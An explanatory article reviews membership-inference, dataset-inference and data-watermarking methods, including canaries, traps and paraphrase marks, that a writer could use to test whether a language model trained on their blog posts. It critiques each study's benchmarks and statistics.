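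The order matters because documents that came late in training were easier to detect than early ones, which the model had partly forgotten. Hayes and colleagues also found that the most detectable documents tended to be longer and to contain more uncommon words. Ilse can't know when a company's model met her post, but she can pick a long post full of reed-maker's vocabulary over a short note about opening hours. (Detectability says little about whether a model can recite the post. In the same experiments the two were unrelated.)

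### Tests that need only the model's replies

All these tests need the probabilities the model assigns to the writer's words, which chat services don't give. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, use repeated sampling instead. They give the model the first half of a text and ask it to continue as close to word for word as it can. They do this 50 times (100 for books) and compare every continuation with the real second half.

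The main measure, coverage, is the share of the real ending that the model's continuation reproduces, counting only matching runs of at least a minimum length. If the real ending has 200 tokens and 30 of them lie in such runs, coverage is 15%. The test keeps the best score from all attempts, on the reasoning that a model will rarely reproduce the ending of an unseen text by accident, but may reproduce a memorized ending only once in fifty tries.

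An older text-only test, DE-COP, is a multiple-choice quiz. Another model writes three paraphrases of a passage, and the tester asks the target model 24 times which of the four versions is the original. If the target picks the original more often than chance, the tester infers that it was trained on the passage. On Wikipedia text, Hallinan and colleagues found that the quiz did no better than guessing with most models, possibly because weaker models are poor at answering quizzes. It did well only on famous books, with AUCs of 0.68 to 0.85 for three versions of GPT-3.5.

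Hallinan and colleagues tested deployed OpenAI models, and they measured the same models in two ways. In both, the assumed members were Wikipedia texts from before 2017, which the company had presumably collected. In one benchmark the non-members were articles written after March 2024. In the other, they were 2024 or later versions of the *same* articles, which keeps the subjects alike. The AUCs for coverage were:

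| Model | Non-members: newer articles | Non-members: newer versions of the same articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Most of GPT-4o's 0.83 disappears when the articles cover the same subjects. Hallinan and colleagues conclude that newer models are harder to test for membership. The right-hand column fits that conclusion, but in the left-hand column the newer models look easier to test, so the trend depends on the choice of non-members.

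The matched benchmark may also err in the other direction, because a rewritten article can keep sentences from a version the model trained on. The Pile and its held-back documents provide a cleaner check, on which coverage scored 0.53 or 0.54 for Pythia models of every size tested. Hallinan and colleagues got much better results on post-training data, up to 0.86 for the text-only test and 0.92 for plain loss. The members in that experiment came from instruction datasets that the developers of a model called TÜLU had chosen, and the non-members came from datasets they had rejected, so the two groups may differ in ways that raise the scores.

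### GPT-5, Claude and Gemini

The highest scores on commercial models come from Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*. They argue that long continuations are a bad way to probe a model, because after a few words the reply diverges from the original and gives little information about it. Their method, SimMIA, tests one word at a time. The tester shows the model the beginning of the text, samples the next word several times, and scores how often the samples match the real word. The tester then adds the real word to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one. One version counts only exact matches, and another gives partial credit for words with a similar meaning.

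The tester then repeats the procedure with several unrelated texts, known to be non-members, pasted before the excerpt. This disturbs the model's predictions for members more than for non-members, and the final score is based on the ratio between the disturbed and undisturbed results. On an open model, sampling long continuations instead of single words cut the AUC on 32-word excerpts from 0.70 to 0.56, and leaving out the disturbance cut it to 0.57. The method also takes many queries. With ten samples a word, a 32-word excerpt needs about 620 sampled words, and a thousand-word post would need around 20,000.

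On three deployed models, the results were:

| Model | AUC, exact matches | AUC, similar words count | Members caught at a 5% false positive rate (better version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.902 | 0.757 | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.774 | 0.754 | 33% |

Those figures may not apply to blog posts, though a person could learn a good deal from one test if they did. The members were again Wikipedia passages about 2015 and 2016, while the non-members covered events from March to September 2025. In this kind of comparison, coverage scored 0.83 on GPT-4o, but it scored 0.55 when the subjects matched. Yi and Li did not run the matched version on the three commercial models, so nobody knows what the score would have been instead of 0.902. The sample was also small, with roughly 110 non-members, so a 5% false positive rate means five or six texts.

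SimMIA's AUC was between 0.53 and 0.54 on Hacker News forum posts, with Pythia models as the target. Commercial models may well memorize more than Pythia does, but Wikipedia is also unusual because other sites copy it so widely. A passage from 2015 has probably appeared many times in a commercial model's training data.

### The same test, two very different scores

New methods keep appearing for models that do give out probabilities. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, correct the loss for the model's uncertainty. They measure that uncertainty with entropy, which is low when the model is nearly sure of the next word and high when it spreads its guesses over many words. After "once upon a", a low loss on "time" is no evidence of anything. A low loss on a word that the model had little reason to expect is more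 interesting. So the score subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the loss at each token:

$$S(x) = \text{average of } (\text{loss}_j - \lambda \cdot \text{entropy}_j)$$

Here $j$ runs over the tokens that appear for the first time in the text, because a repeated word is easy to predict from its earlier appearance. The strength of the correction is set by $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a token with a loss of 2 scores 1 if the entropy was 2, but −0.5 if the entropy was 5. Lower scores count as evidence of membership.

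Ke and colleagues report average AUCs up to 3.5% better than those of existing methods on open models of up to 20 billion weights. They did not test a deployed model. WikiMIA, one of their two main benchmarks, compares old Wikipedia articles with newer ones, so a method could improve on it by getting better at detecting training or by getting better at detecting old subjects.

*Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, from the company that makes the Brave browser, describes CAMIA, a method that combines several signals. On arXiv papers, with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion weights, CAMIA raised the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate from 20.11% to 32%, which is high for such a strict cut-off. Duan and colleagues built the benchmark, MIMIR, by drawing members and non-members from the same sources, which seems reassuring.

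But there is more than one version of MIMIR. Yi and Li used a "7-gram" version, which appears to be the one where non-members share few seven-word runs with the training data. Both they and Duan and colleagues ran the plain loss test on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, and the AUCs can be set side by side:

| Source of the texts | Duan and colleagues, ordinary non-members | Yi and Li, 7-gram version |
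|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 0.485 | 0.929 |
| arXiv papers | 0.521 | 0.784 |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 0.504 | 0.776 |
| Wikipedia | 0.514 | 0.664 |
| Hacker News | 0.513 | 0.607 |
| General web pages | 0.511 | 0.570 |

The test and the model are the same, so the non-members must account for nearly all of the gap. If a benchmark removes every non-member that resembles the training data, the remaining ones are unusual, and a model will have a high loss on unusual text whether or not its developer held it out of training. This filtering makes the labels cleaner, but the benchmark doesn't filter the members to match.

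Brave's baseline of 20% looks too high to have come from a comparison with ordinary non-members. None of the five tests that Duan and colleagues tried with arXiv papers and the same model had an AUC above 0.531, and it would be odd for a test that barely beats guessing overall to catch a fifth of members at such a strict cut-off. CAMIA may be an improvement over its rivals, but I wouldn't assume its 32% applies to a blogger's posts.

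### What one post can tell its author

If the model has **open weights**, Ilse can download it and compute any of the loss-based scores herself. The reference test had the best result on general web pages with like-for-like non-members, 0.582. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, that test would catch about 2% of members at a 1% false positive rate, and a positive result would raise her estimate that the model was trained on her text from 50% to about 68%. LiRA, at its best result in ordinary training, 0.699, would catch between 5% and 6% of members, and a positive would raise her estimate from 50% to 85%. These figures are rough because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, but the detection rates are close to the 3.8% that Banaei and colleagues measured with a nearly ideal comparison model.

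Both calculations assume more favorable conditions than hers. LiRA's figure depends on 128 reference models trained on the same kind of data as the target, and the 1% assumes that she has suitable non-members to set the cut-off. A negative result is again almost no evidence that the model wasn't trained on her writing.

The exception, as in the Hubble experiments, is a text that exists in dozens of copies.

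With a **chat service**, she sees only the replies. She can switch off web search and memory, paste in the first half of a post and ask for the rest fifty times. GPT-4o's score of 0.55 on matched Wikipedia articles is the most relevant figure for a deployed model. On the same bell-curve assumption, a positive result at a 1% false positive rate would raise her estimate that the model was trained on her post from 50% to about 61%. Her posts have far fewer copies than a Wikipedia article, so she should expect the test to work less well on them. The scores near 0.9 on newer models are a reason to repeat the matched experiment on those models. Until someone does, a few overlapping phrases in a chatbot's reply shouldn't change her estimate much. A long passage that matches the half she kept back would be stronger evidence, provided that the passage is distinctive and isn't quoted elsewhere.

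## Experiments that pool many texts by one person

Ilse Brandt has about 300 posts online, and a company that collected one of them probably collected many. A score that is nearly useless for a single post may become useful when she averages it over all of them. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper about detecting test questions that leaked into training data, calls this "a different and much easier statistical problem".

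### How weak scores add up

Suppose the scores of different posts have a standard deviation of 1, because some posts are easier to predict than others, and training on a post shifts its score by 0.18 on average. That gives an AUC of 0.55, and the shift is too small to detect from one post. But the standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of posts, to 0.1 for 100 posts and about 0.04 for 600. The average shift is still 0.18, which is more than four times the standard deviation for 600 posts.

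To work out how many posts a writer needs, assume that the posts are independent, that the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the model trained on either all of the posts or none. If $d$ is the shift in standard deviations, the number of posts is

$$n = \left(\frac{3.09 + 1.28}{d}\right)^2, \qquad d = \sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. A cut-off 3.09 standard errors above the non-member average wrongly flags 0.1% of writers whose posts weren't in the training data. For the test to catch 90% of writers whose posts were in the training data, their average has to be another 1.28 standard errors above the cut-off.

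| AUC on a single post | Shift $d$ | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.035 | about 15,000 |
| 0.52 | 0.07 | about 3,800 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | about 600 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | about 150 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | about 35 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of posts needed, so the choice of row matters a great deal. Duan and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58 on general web pages. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members from the OLMo 2 models' data for vocabulary and, where they could, for date and quality. On pretraining text, the plain loss had an average AUC of 0.56 and the zlib test 0.59. The zlib test averaged 0.68 over all stages of training, but curated maths problems account for much of that. They also discarded non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data, which can raise scores, so 0.59 may be too high for a blog.

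Two of the assumptions also make the test look stronger than it is. One is that the crawler took all of Ilse's posts. If it took only half, the average shift halves and she needs four times as many posts. The other is that the average score of non-members is known exactly. If she has to estimate it from an equal number of unseen posts, she needs twice as many old posts, or about 1,200 old posts and 1,200 unseen ones at an AUC of 0.55.

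### Errors that don't average out

Averaging removes random variation, but it doesn't remove a systematic difference between the posts under test and the posts used for comparison. Suppose the model trained on none of Ilse's writing, and her comparison posts are harder to predict by a tenth of a standard deviation, perhaps because they are newer. That difference alone would give an AUC of 0.53, which is small enough to miss. With a cut-off that should wrongly flag 0.1% of writers, the real false positive rate is:

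| Posts | Real false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 400 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| 2,000 | 92% |

So a larger sample makes the wrong answer more likely, and also makes it look more certain.

*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* reports an experiment that pooled a real blogger's posts. The researchers started from a Pythia model and chose posts published after the release of its training data, the Pile, so that it couldn't already have trained on them. They split the posts at random into three groups, fine-tuned the model on one group for a single pass, and tested the second group against the third. The pooled test classified the second group as training data, although the model had trained on neither the second group nor the third. The p-value (the chance of a gap this large if the model had not trained on the posts) was 0.002 with five passages from each post,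 and below 0.001 with ten or more.

The shuffling should have removed any trend in date or subject, but each post has its own topic, so the two groups still happened to use somewhat different words. A classifier without access to the model could barely tell the groups apart, with an AUC of 0.52 at five passages per post and 0.59 at twenty-five.

I suspect part of the problem is that the test treats passages as independent, but twenty-five passages from one post about reed tuning are much alike. If their scores have a correlation of 0.2, they carry as much information as about four independent passages. Cutting Ilse's 300 posts into 7,500 passages therefore doesn't give her 7,500 independent samples.

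A mismatched comparison set can also make a whole study look successful. Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, combined word probabilities across entire documents and reported an AUC of 0.856 for books and 0.678 for scientific papers. Their non-members were documents that had become available after the model's release. They later added a footnote saying that this difference between the two groups, rather than the model's memory, might explain the scores. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched members and non-members, the AUCs of existing tests changed by up to 0.42.

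### Collections of pretraining text

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduced the pooled test that most later work builds on. The test needs a set of suspect texts and a set of private texts of the same kind that the model can't have trained on.

1. The tester splits each set in half and computes 52 scores for every text, most of them variants of the loss, the neighbourhood test and the reference test.
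2. With the first halves, a simple linear model learns which scores best separate the suspect texts from the private ones. This step matters because a score that works on one kind of text often fails on another.
3. The tester applies the learned combination to the second halves and uses a t-test, a standard check of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

They tried this on Pythia models, with each of the Pile's 20 sources as a suspect set and held-back text from the same source as the private set. With 1,000 texts and the 12-billion-weight model, the p-value was below 0.1 for every source, and often as low as 10⁻³⁰. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the sources. When both sets came from the held-back text, the p-value was never below 0.1.

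The detections are convincing, but the absence of false positives is less so. A test that was wrong 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 20 comparisons, and 14% is far too high for an accusation. Random splits of one source are also a best case. Maini and colleagues suggest that writers use unpublished drafts, but the objection about drafts and published text applies here too. They also assume that someone, such as a court-appointed arbiter, can get the model's loss.

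Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, adapted the method to measure how its accuracy grows with the amount of text. They used Pythia models and the Pile again, and pooled up to 500 documents. The same bell-curve assumptions give a prediction to compare with their results:

$$\text{AUC}_n = \Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\right)$$

If each document counts as one independent text with the AUC they measured for a paragraph, the prediction for 500 documents is close to what they found with the 6.9-billion-weight model:

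| Source | One paragraph | One document | 500 documents | Predicted for 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.528 | 0.697 | 0.943 | 0.94 |
| Wikipedia | 0.523 | 0.560 | 0.844 | 0.90 |
| Hacker News | 0.511 | 0.513 | 0.709 | 0.73 |

The agreement for arXiv may be partly luck. Elsewhere, the paper reports a paragraph score of 0.557 for that source, and with that score the formula would predict a nearly perfect result.

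The averages also hide a lot of variation. On Hacker News, the score of 0.709 had a standard deviation of 0.34 over five random repeats, so one repeat could be nearly perfect and another worse than guessing. On general web pages, the source most like a blog, pooling 500 documents gave a score of only 0.55. Pooling didn't help when the score for a single paragraph was no better than chance.

The collections were also very large. An arXiv paper in the Pile averages about 15,000 tokens, so a collection of 500 papers comes to 7.5 million tokens, or more than 5,000 posts of the length Ilse writes. The test did barely better than chance on collections of a few dozen papers. The researchers also gave it 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members to learn from, which an outsider testing a commercial model wouldn't have.

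### Stronger traces after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data sets are much smaller than pretraining data, and developers often train on them several times, so each text changes the model more. Puerto and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model on Wikipedia articles for four passes. Before fine-tuning, pooling 500 documents gave an AUC of about 0.65. Afterwards, pooling 100 documents gave more than 0.9, and 500 gave 0.997. Testing single paragraphs still gave only 0.577.

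They also tested Phi-2, a small model fine-tuned on question-answering data. The test's AUC was 0.793 on one sentence and 0.993 on a set of 20 questions. Mixed sets were harder to classify, and when half of the questions were not in the training data, the test classified the set as training data about half of the time.

In *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) asked whether a single user could tell that a model was trained on their text. They trained small word-prediction, translation and dialogue networks from scratch, on data sets closer in size to those used for fine-tuning than for pretraining. For each word the user wrote, the auditor looks up how high the model ranked that word among its guesses, so the test doesn't need the model's probabilities. An unusually high rank for a rare word suggests that the model trained on the sentence. The auditor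 learns which ranks are unusual from ten imitation models trained on other people's text.

With 300 users in the training data, the audit identified every user correctly. With 4,000 Reddit users, the AUC was around 0.9, but more than a fifth of the people the audit flagged were not in the training data. The audit did considerably worse with 10,000 users. Choosing sentences with rare words helped so much that eight such sentences gave nearly perfect results.

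The audit needs a long list of the model's guesses. When the Reddit model returned only its 50 most likely words, the AUC fell from 1 to 0.65, and with a single word it was 0.55. Song and Shmatikov expected their method to fail on models trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of users, and commercial models are trained on text from many more people.

These tests need the text that may have been in the training data. Sometimes a person doesn't know which of their emails or chats a company used. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested whether *other* writing by the same person would do. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, on some of each user's texts and kept 10% back for the test. The score compares the fine-tuned model $p_\theta$ with the model before fine-tuning, $p_{\text{ref}}$, on $m$ of the held-back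 texts:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{p_\theta(x^{(i)})}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^{(i)})}$$

If fine-tuning made a person's unseen writing easier to predict, the model was probably trained on that person's writing. A test based on this idea had an AUC of 0.88 for emails from the energy company Enron, 0.66 for news sites (each site counted as a user) and 0.56 for Reddit commenters. On the news data, going from one held-back article to 50 raised the AUC only from 0.62 to 0.68. Pooling more of a person's text doesn't help much when the model learned little about that person.

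Kandpal and colleagues trace the differences to two causes, which they also derive mathematically in a simplified setting. The first is the share of the data that each contributor supplies. The Enron data set has only 136 senders, so each makes up a large share of it. When they cut each altered news site's contribution from 100 articles to five, the AUC dropped from 0.77 to almost chance. The second is how distinctive the texts are, and emails stand out because they contain names, greetings and signatures. When they added a repeated phrase to every text by some Reddit users, ten tokens were enough to raise the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65.

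This experiment is the closest to Ilse's pasted drafts. If the company fine-tuned on her chats, she could in principle test for it with drafts she never pasted, and a phrase she always uses would help. But she would need the model's probabilities and a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. A company with millions of users would also probably have only a few of her conversations among many others.

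### Asking a model who somebody is

Another way to pool evidence is to look for what a model knows about a person from all the text that mentions them. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes a test in which the tester gives the model a name and about 20 clues, such as places and other people connected with the person, and asks who the person is. The tester then repeats the question with the clues reordered, with some clues missing, or at a different temperature (a setting that controls how random the replies are). The replies should be similar if the model knows the person and contradict each other if it is guessing, so a classifier scores their similarity. The method doesn't need the model's probabilities and uses at most 25 queries per person.

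On OpenLLaMA, an open model with 7 billion weights, the best AUC was 0.97. The version that varied which clues it gave correctly identified up to 72.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate. On Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model whose training data isn't public, the best AUC was 0.938, and about half of members were identified at the same false positive rate.

These figures come from an easy comparison. The members were people with Wikipedia pages. For the non-members, Zhu and Yang joined halves of two real names and took each clue from a different, unrelated page. A real person's clues fit together, so a model might give consistent answers about "a French engineer born in Dijon" from the clues alone, even if the name never appeared in its training data. Qwen sometimes replied that the clues looked like a random assortment. The experiment did not test anyone like Ilse, an obscure but real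 person whose clues fit together.

Even a correct positive would show only that the model had trained on text about her, such as the newspaper profile.

### The audit of O'Reilly Media's books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) is the best-known pooled test of a deployed commercial model. It uses books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of programming and business books founded by Tim O'Reilly, one of the researchers. Anyone can read the first 1,500 characters of every chapter and all of chapters one and four online, but the rest is behind a paywall. If a model recognises the paywalled text, the company that trained it may have got the books some way other than through the free pages.

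The researchers cut 34 books into 13,962 passages of about 120 words. They gave each model the DE-COP multiple-choice quiz on these passages and averaged the results over each book. They then compared books published before each model's knowledge cutoff with books published after it:

| Model | AUC, public text | AUC, paywalled text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.55 | 0.56 |
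| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Rosenblat and colleagues conclude that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly books, but they found little sign that it trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on them. They call the finding preliminary.

The study uses many passages but few books, so it is smaller than it looks. For GPT-4o, the paper's list leaves 19 books from before the cutoff and only five from after it. The AUC of 0.82 for paywalled text means that the book from before the cutoff scored higher in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96, and the one for public text runs from 0.36 to 0.93. These intervals overlap too much to show that GPT-4o recognises the paywalled text better than the public text. For single passages, the gap was only 0.64 against 0.60.

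Dates are the other difficulty, since every non-member is a newer book. The researchers argue that changes in language over time can't explain the result, because GPT-4o Mini has the same cutoff as GPT-4o and scored near chance. This supports their argument, but Mini is also a weaker model. On books published after the cutoff, it picked the original passage 57% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. A model that is better at the quiz may also be better at using whatever makes older books easier. The researchers acknowledge that Mini may have scored low because it has a smaller memory, not because its training data was different.

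The audit also can't show how any of the text reached GPT-4o. All of the books were in LibGen, a pirate library, but the researchers acknowledge that users may have pasted excerpts into ChatGPT. I think the result is moderate evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on some of these books, but very little evidence about any particular one.

### Who has enough text

At an AUC of 0.55, it takes 600 texts, which is more than eleven years of work for a weekly columnist and less than two for somebody who posts every day. A newspaper or publisher has plenty. A person with 10,000 forum comments also has many texts, but very short texts give weaker scores. In Puerto and colleagues' pretraining experiments, single sentences from arXiv, Hacker News and Wikipedia scored between 0.50 and 0.51.

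Ilse's 300 posts would give her about a 50% chance of detecting that a model was trained on them, at a 0.1% false positive rate, if the single-post AUC were 0.55, and about a 3% chance if it were 0.52. These figures apply to a model with open weights. With a chat service, Hallinan and colleagues' test would need fifty attempts per post, or 15,000 replies for the whole blog.

A writer with 600 posts is the first person so far for whom a negative result could be informative. If the AUC is 0.55, the test misses only 10% of such writers whose posts were in the training data, and a negative result lowers a 50% suspicion to 9%. If the AUC is 0.52, the test misses 91% of them, and the suspicion only falls to 48%. She can't find out which AUC is right without posts she already knows were in the training data.

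If the comparison posts are fair, a positive result would raise the 50% to 99.9%. If they have the small bias from the earlier example, a tenth of a standard deviation, the same result would raise it to about 79%. A writer can start making a fair comparison now by finishing posts in pairs and tossing a coin to decide which of each pair to publish. The unpublished posts must stay off the web and out of chatbots, and the writer has to count posts, not paragraphs, when working out how strong the result is.

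## Marks planted before publication

Ilse can get a fair comparison without writing every post twice. She can add a random string, called a canary, to each page and keep a list of the strings she might have added instead. This is the only kind of statistical test that lets a writer calculate the false positive rate.

### Why the false positive rate has a limit

Suppose Ilse's computer generates 1,000 random nine-digit numbers and picks one at random, 730418652. She puts that number in the code of all 300 of her posts, in an element that browsers don't display, and keeps the other 999 private. A year later she computes a new model's loss on all 1,000 numbers. If the company didn't train the model on her marked pages, the chance that her published number has the lowest loss is at most one in 1,000.

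Zhang and colleagues give the general rule. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of strings the writer drew from, and suppose the test flags the published string when its loss is among the $k$ lowest. Then

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of strings in the set.

If the model didn't train on the published number, Ilse's choice had no influence on it, so its loss on each of the 1,000 numbers would have been the same whichever one she had published. At most $k$ of those numbers can have one of the $k$ lowest losses. She picked hers at random, so the chance that she picked one of them is at most $k$ in 1,000. This holds for any model, so she doesn't need to know what else was in the training data or how the company trained on it. Some numbers may be much easier to predict than others, but her random choice didn't favor the easy ones.

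If the test finds the mark half the time when the company did train on Ilse's writing, and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, a positive result multiplies the odds that the company trained on it by 500. This raises the probability from 10% to 98%. A negative result lowers it to about 5%.

The rule has two conditions. The writer must draw the mark at random, so she can't use her birthday. Publishing the mark also must not change anything else in the training data. A hidden number that no reader sees should meet this second condition, but a hero's name in a famous novel doesn't.

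To convince others, Ilse must also show that she chose the number before she saw the model's losses. She can do this by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a code computed from the number that doesn't reveal it and that she can't later match to a different number. She should also fix $k$ in advance and count every model she tests. With $k = 1$ and ten models, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 1%.

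### How many copies a model needs

The rule limits false positives, but that limit would hold even for a test that never detected anything. Detection depends on how strongly training on the mark changed the model.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted marks in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion weights that its developers trained on 3 trillion tokens. They generated meaningless sequences of words, called traps, and inserted a different one into each of 6,000 public-domain books, between 1 and 1,000 times. For comparison they generated more sequences in the same way and left them out. These are the AUCs for their best test, a version of the reference test:

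| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

A single trap was close to undetectable at every length. The best AUC, 0.748, required 100,000 tokens of trap text per book, about the length of an average book in the collection. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test with that AUC would catch only about 8% of traps at a 1% false positive rate. Traps made of more surprising words were easier to detect, with an AUC of about 0.8 against 0.65 for the most predictable ones.

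Results were much better in Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*. They add the same random string of characters to the end of every document in a collection. The test measures how many standard deviations the model's loss on that string falls below its average loss on other random strings. In small models, adding more marked documents strengthened the result up to about 200 and made little difference after that. Longer strings also helped, because the average loss over 80 characters varies less from one random string to another than the average over 10.

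They then marked 256 documents with an 80-character string. As they increased the rest of the training data to 12 billion tokens, the mark faded in a model with 70 million weights, but the loss on it barely changed in a model with 410 million.

Wei, Wang and Jia checked a much larger model using marks that were already on the web. Programmers often post hashes, which are random-looking strings computed from files. The researchers looked for hashes from StackExchange in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights trained on 341 billion tokens. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred more than 90 times, with a false positive rate of about 5%. One 128-character hash stood out by about ten standard deviations with only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100 to give a strong result. Two long hashes with many occurrences gave weak results because nearly all the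 copies were in the same document.

A hundred copies were enough in BLOOM but nearly useless in CroissantLLM. The most likely reason is that CroissantLLM was trained on far more text per weight, about 2,300 tokens compared with BLOOM's 2. The largest Hubble model had about 60 tokens per weight, and 64 copies of a passage were almost always detectable in it. A commercial model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 160 billion weights to match that ratio, and the largest commercial models probably have more. Ilse's 300 marked posts may therefore be enough if the mark reaches the training data. This comparison rests on a few very different experiments, so it is only a rough guide.

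### Watermarking by paraphrase

A random string is easy to spot and delete. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Perturb Your Data*, put the mark in the wording instead. Their method, SPECTRA, works like this:

1. A language model writes ten paraphrases of each document.
2. A second model, the scoring model, which hasn't trained on the document, gives the original and each paraphrase a Min-K%++ score. The writer publishes a paraphrase whose score is close to the original's, chosen partly at random.
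3. Later, the writer divides the published version's score by the original's, once with the suspect model and once with the scoring model. Training on the published version should shift this ratio in the suspect model only, so a t-test compares the two ratios across all the documents.

They tested this by continuing to train a Pythia model with 410 million weights on 5 billion more tokens, to which they added the marked documents. There were 500 from each of three sources and 216 from a fourth, each 100 to 200 words long according to the extended version of *Perturb Your Data*. These are the p-values with and without that training:

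| Source | Trained on the marked documents | Not trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.59 |
| Wikipedia | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.02 |
| PubMed | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.02 |
| Scientific papers (PeS2o) | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.003 |

SPECTRA detected all four collections at a threshold of one in 10,000, and 100 to 150 documents were enough. The ordinary Min-K%++ test on single documents had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.55 after the same amount of further training.

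In the right-hand column, though, a model that hadn't trained on the documents gave a p-value of 0.02 or less for three of the four sources. If the test were correct, each source would have only a 2% chance of a p-value that low, and the chance of getting three out of four would be below one in 10,000. The t-test assumes that two models that never trained on the documents would give the same average ratio, and these evidently don't. The test also compares the published paraphrase with another model's scores, not with the paraphrases the writer might have published, so the bound of $k$ divided by the size of the set doesn't apply. A threshold of one in 10,000 therefore doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of one in 10,000, and adding documents would make the bias look more significant.

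STAMP, an earlier method, keeps alternative rephrasings private for comparison, but it uses a t-test. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) tested STAMP on models that hadn't trained on the marked text and found that its false positive rate could exceed the stated level.

Ilse would also have to publish a machine's paraphrase of every post, which a writer who worries about a model copying her voice is unlikely to accept. When people rated 54 of SPECTRA's paraphrases from 1 to 5 for keeping the original's structure, about a quarter averaged below 4.

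### Whether a mark survives cleaning

Developers clean web text before training on it, and each step could remove the mark. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that Apache Nutch, the crawler behind the public web archive Common Crawl, collected it. This test covered only the crawl, after which developers extract the main text from each page and remove duplicates.

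Much deduplication works on whole documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that finds documents with similar runs of words and removes the lower-ranked one of each matching pair. This shouldn't affect a short mark shared by 300 otherwise different posts. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's later open model, describes a step that is more likely to remove a mark. It deletes repeated passages *within* documents, such as headers and footers, and a hidden number at the bottom of every page of a blog closely resembles a footer.

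Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, tested three kinds of mark against such filters, in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Mark | Filter for long repeated passages | Filter for similar documents | Filter designed to find marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10-character string | survived | survived | caught |
| Identical 100-token passage | about half removed | survived | caught |
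| Invented fact in varied wording | survived | survived | survived |

The filter for repeated passages looked for long overlaps, such as runs of 50 tokens. An 80-character random string is easier to detect in the model than a shorter one, but it is probably also long enough for this kind of filter to delete. Varying the copies might help, because Shilov and colleagues found in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* that changing a few tokens in each copy reduced detectability only slightly. But Olmo 3's filter also looks for approximate matches, and none of these experiments tested a mark against it.

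In their experiment, Cui and colleagues invented a dish called Heritage Pie, which supposedly comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. They drew the ingredients and the country at random from lists, so a tester can compare the published combination with the other possible ones. The bound on false positives holds only if nobody repeats the story elsewhere, and a plausible false fact is more likely to spread than a nine-digit number.

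### Detecting a mark from a chatbot's replies

The rank test can use any score, not just loss, as long as the tester computes it the same way for the published mark and the unused ones. A person with only a chat window can therefore use how often the model reproduces each mark as the score.

Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, marked documents with invisible Unicode characters, which leave the visible text unchanged. Each mark has two parts, a cue and a reply, which the writer repeats throughout a document. To test a model, the writer gives it a passage containing the cue and checks whether the invisible reply appears in its output.

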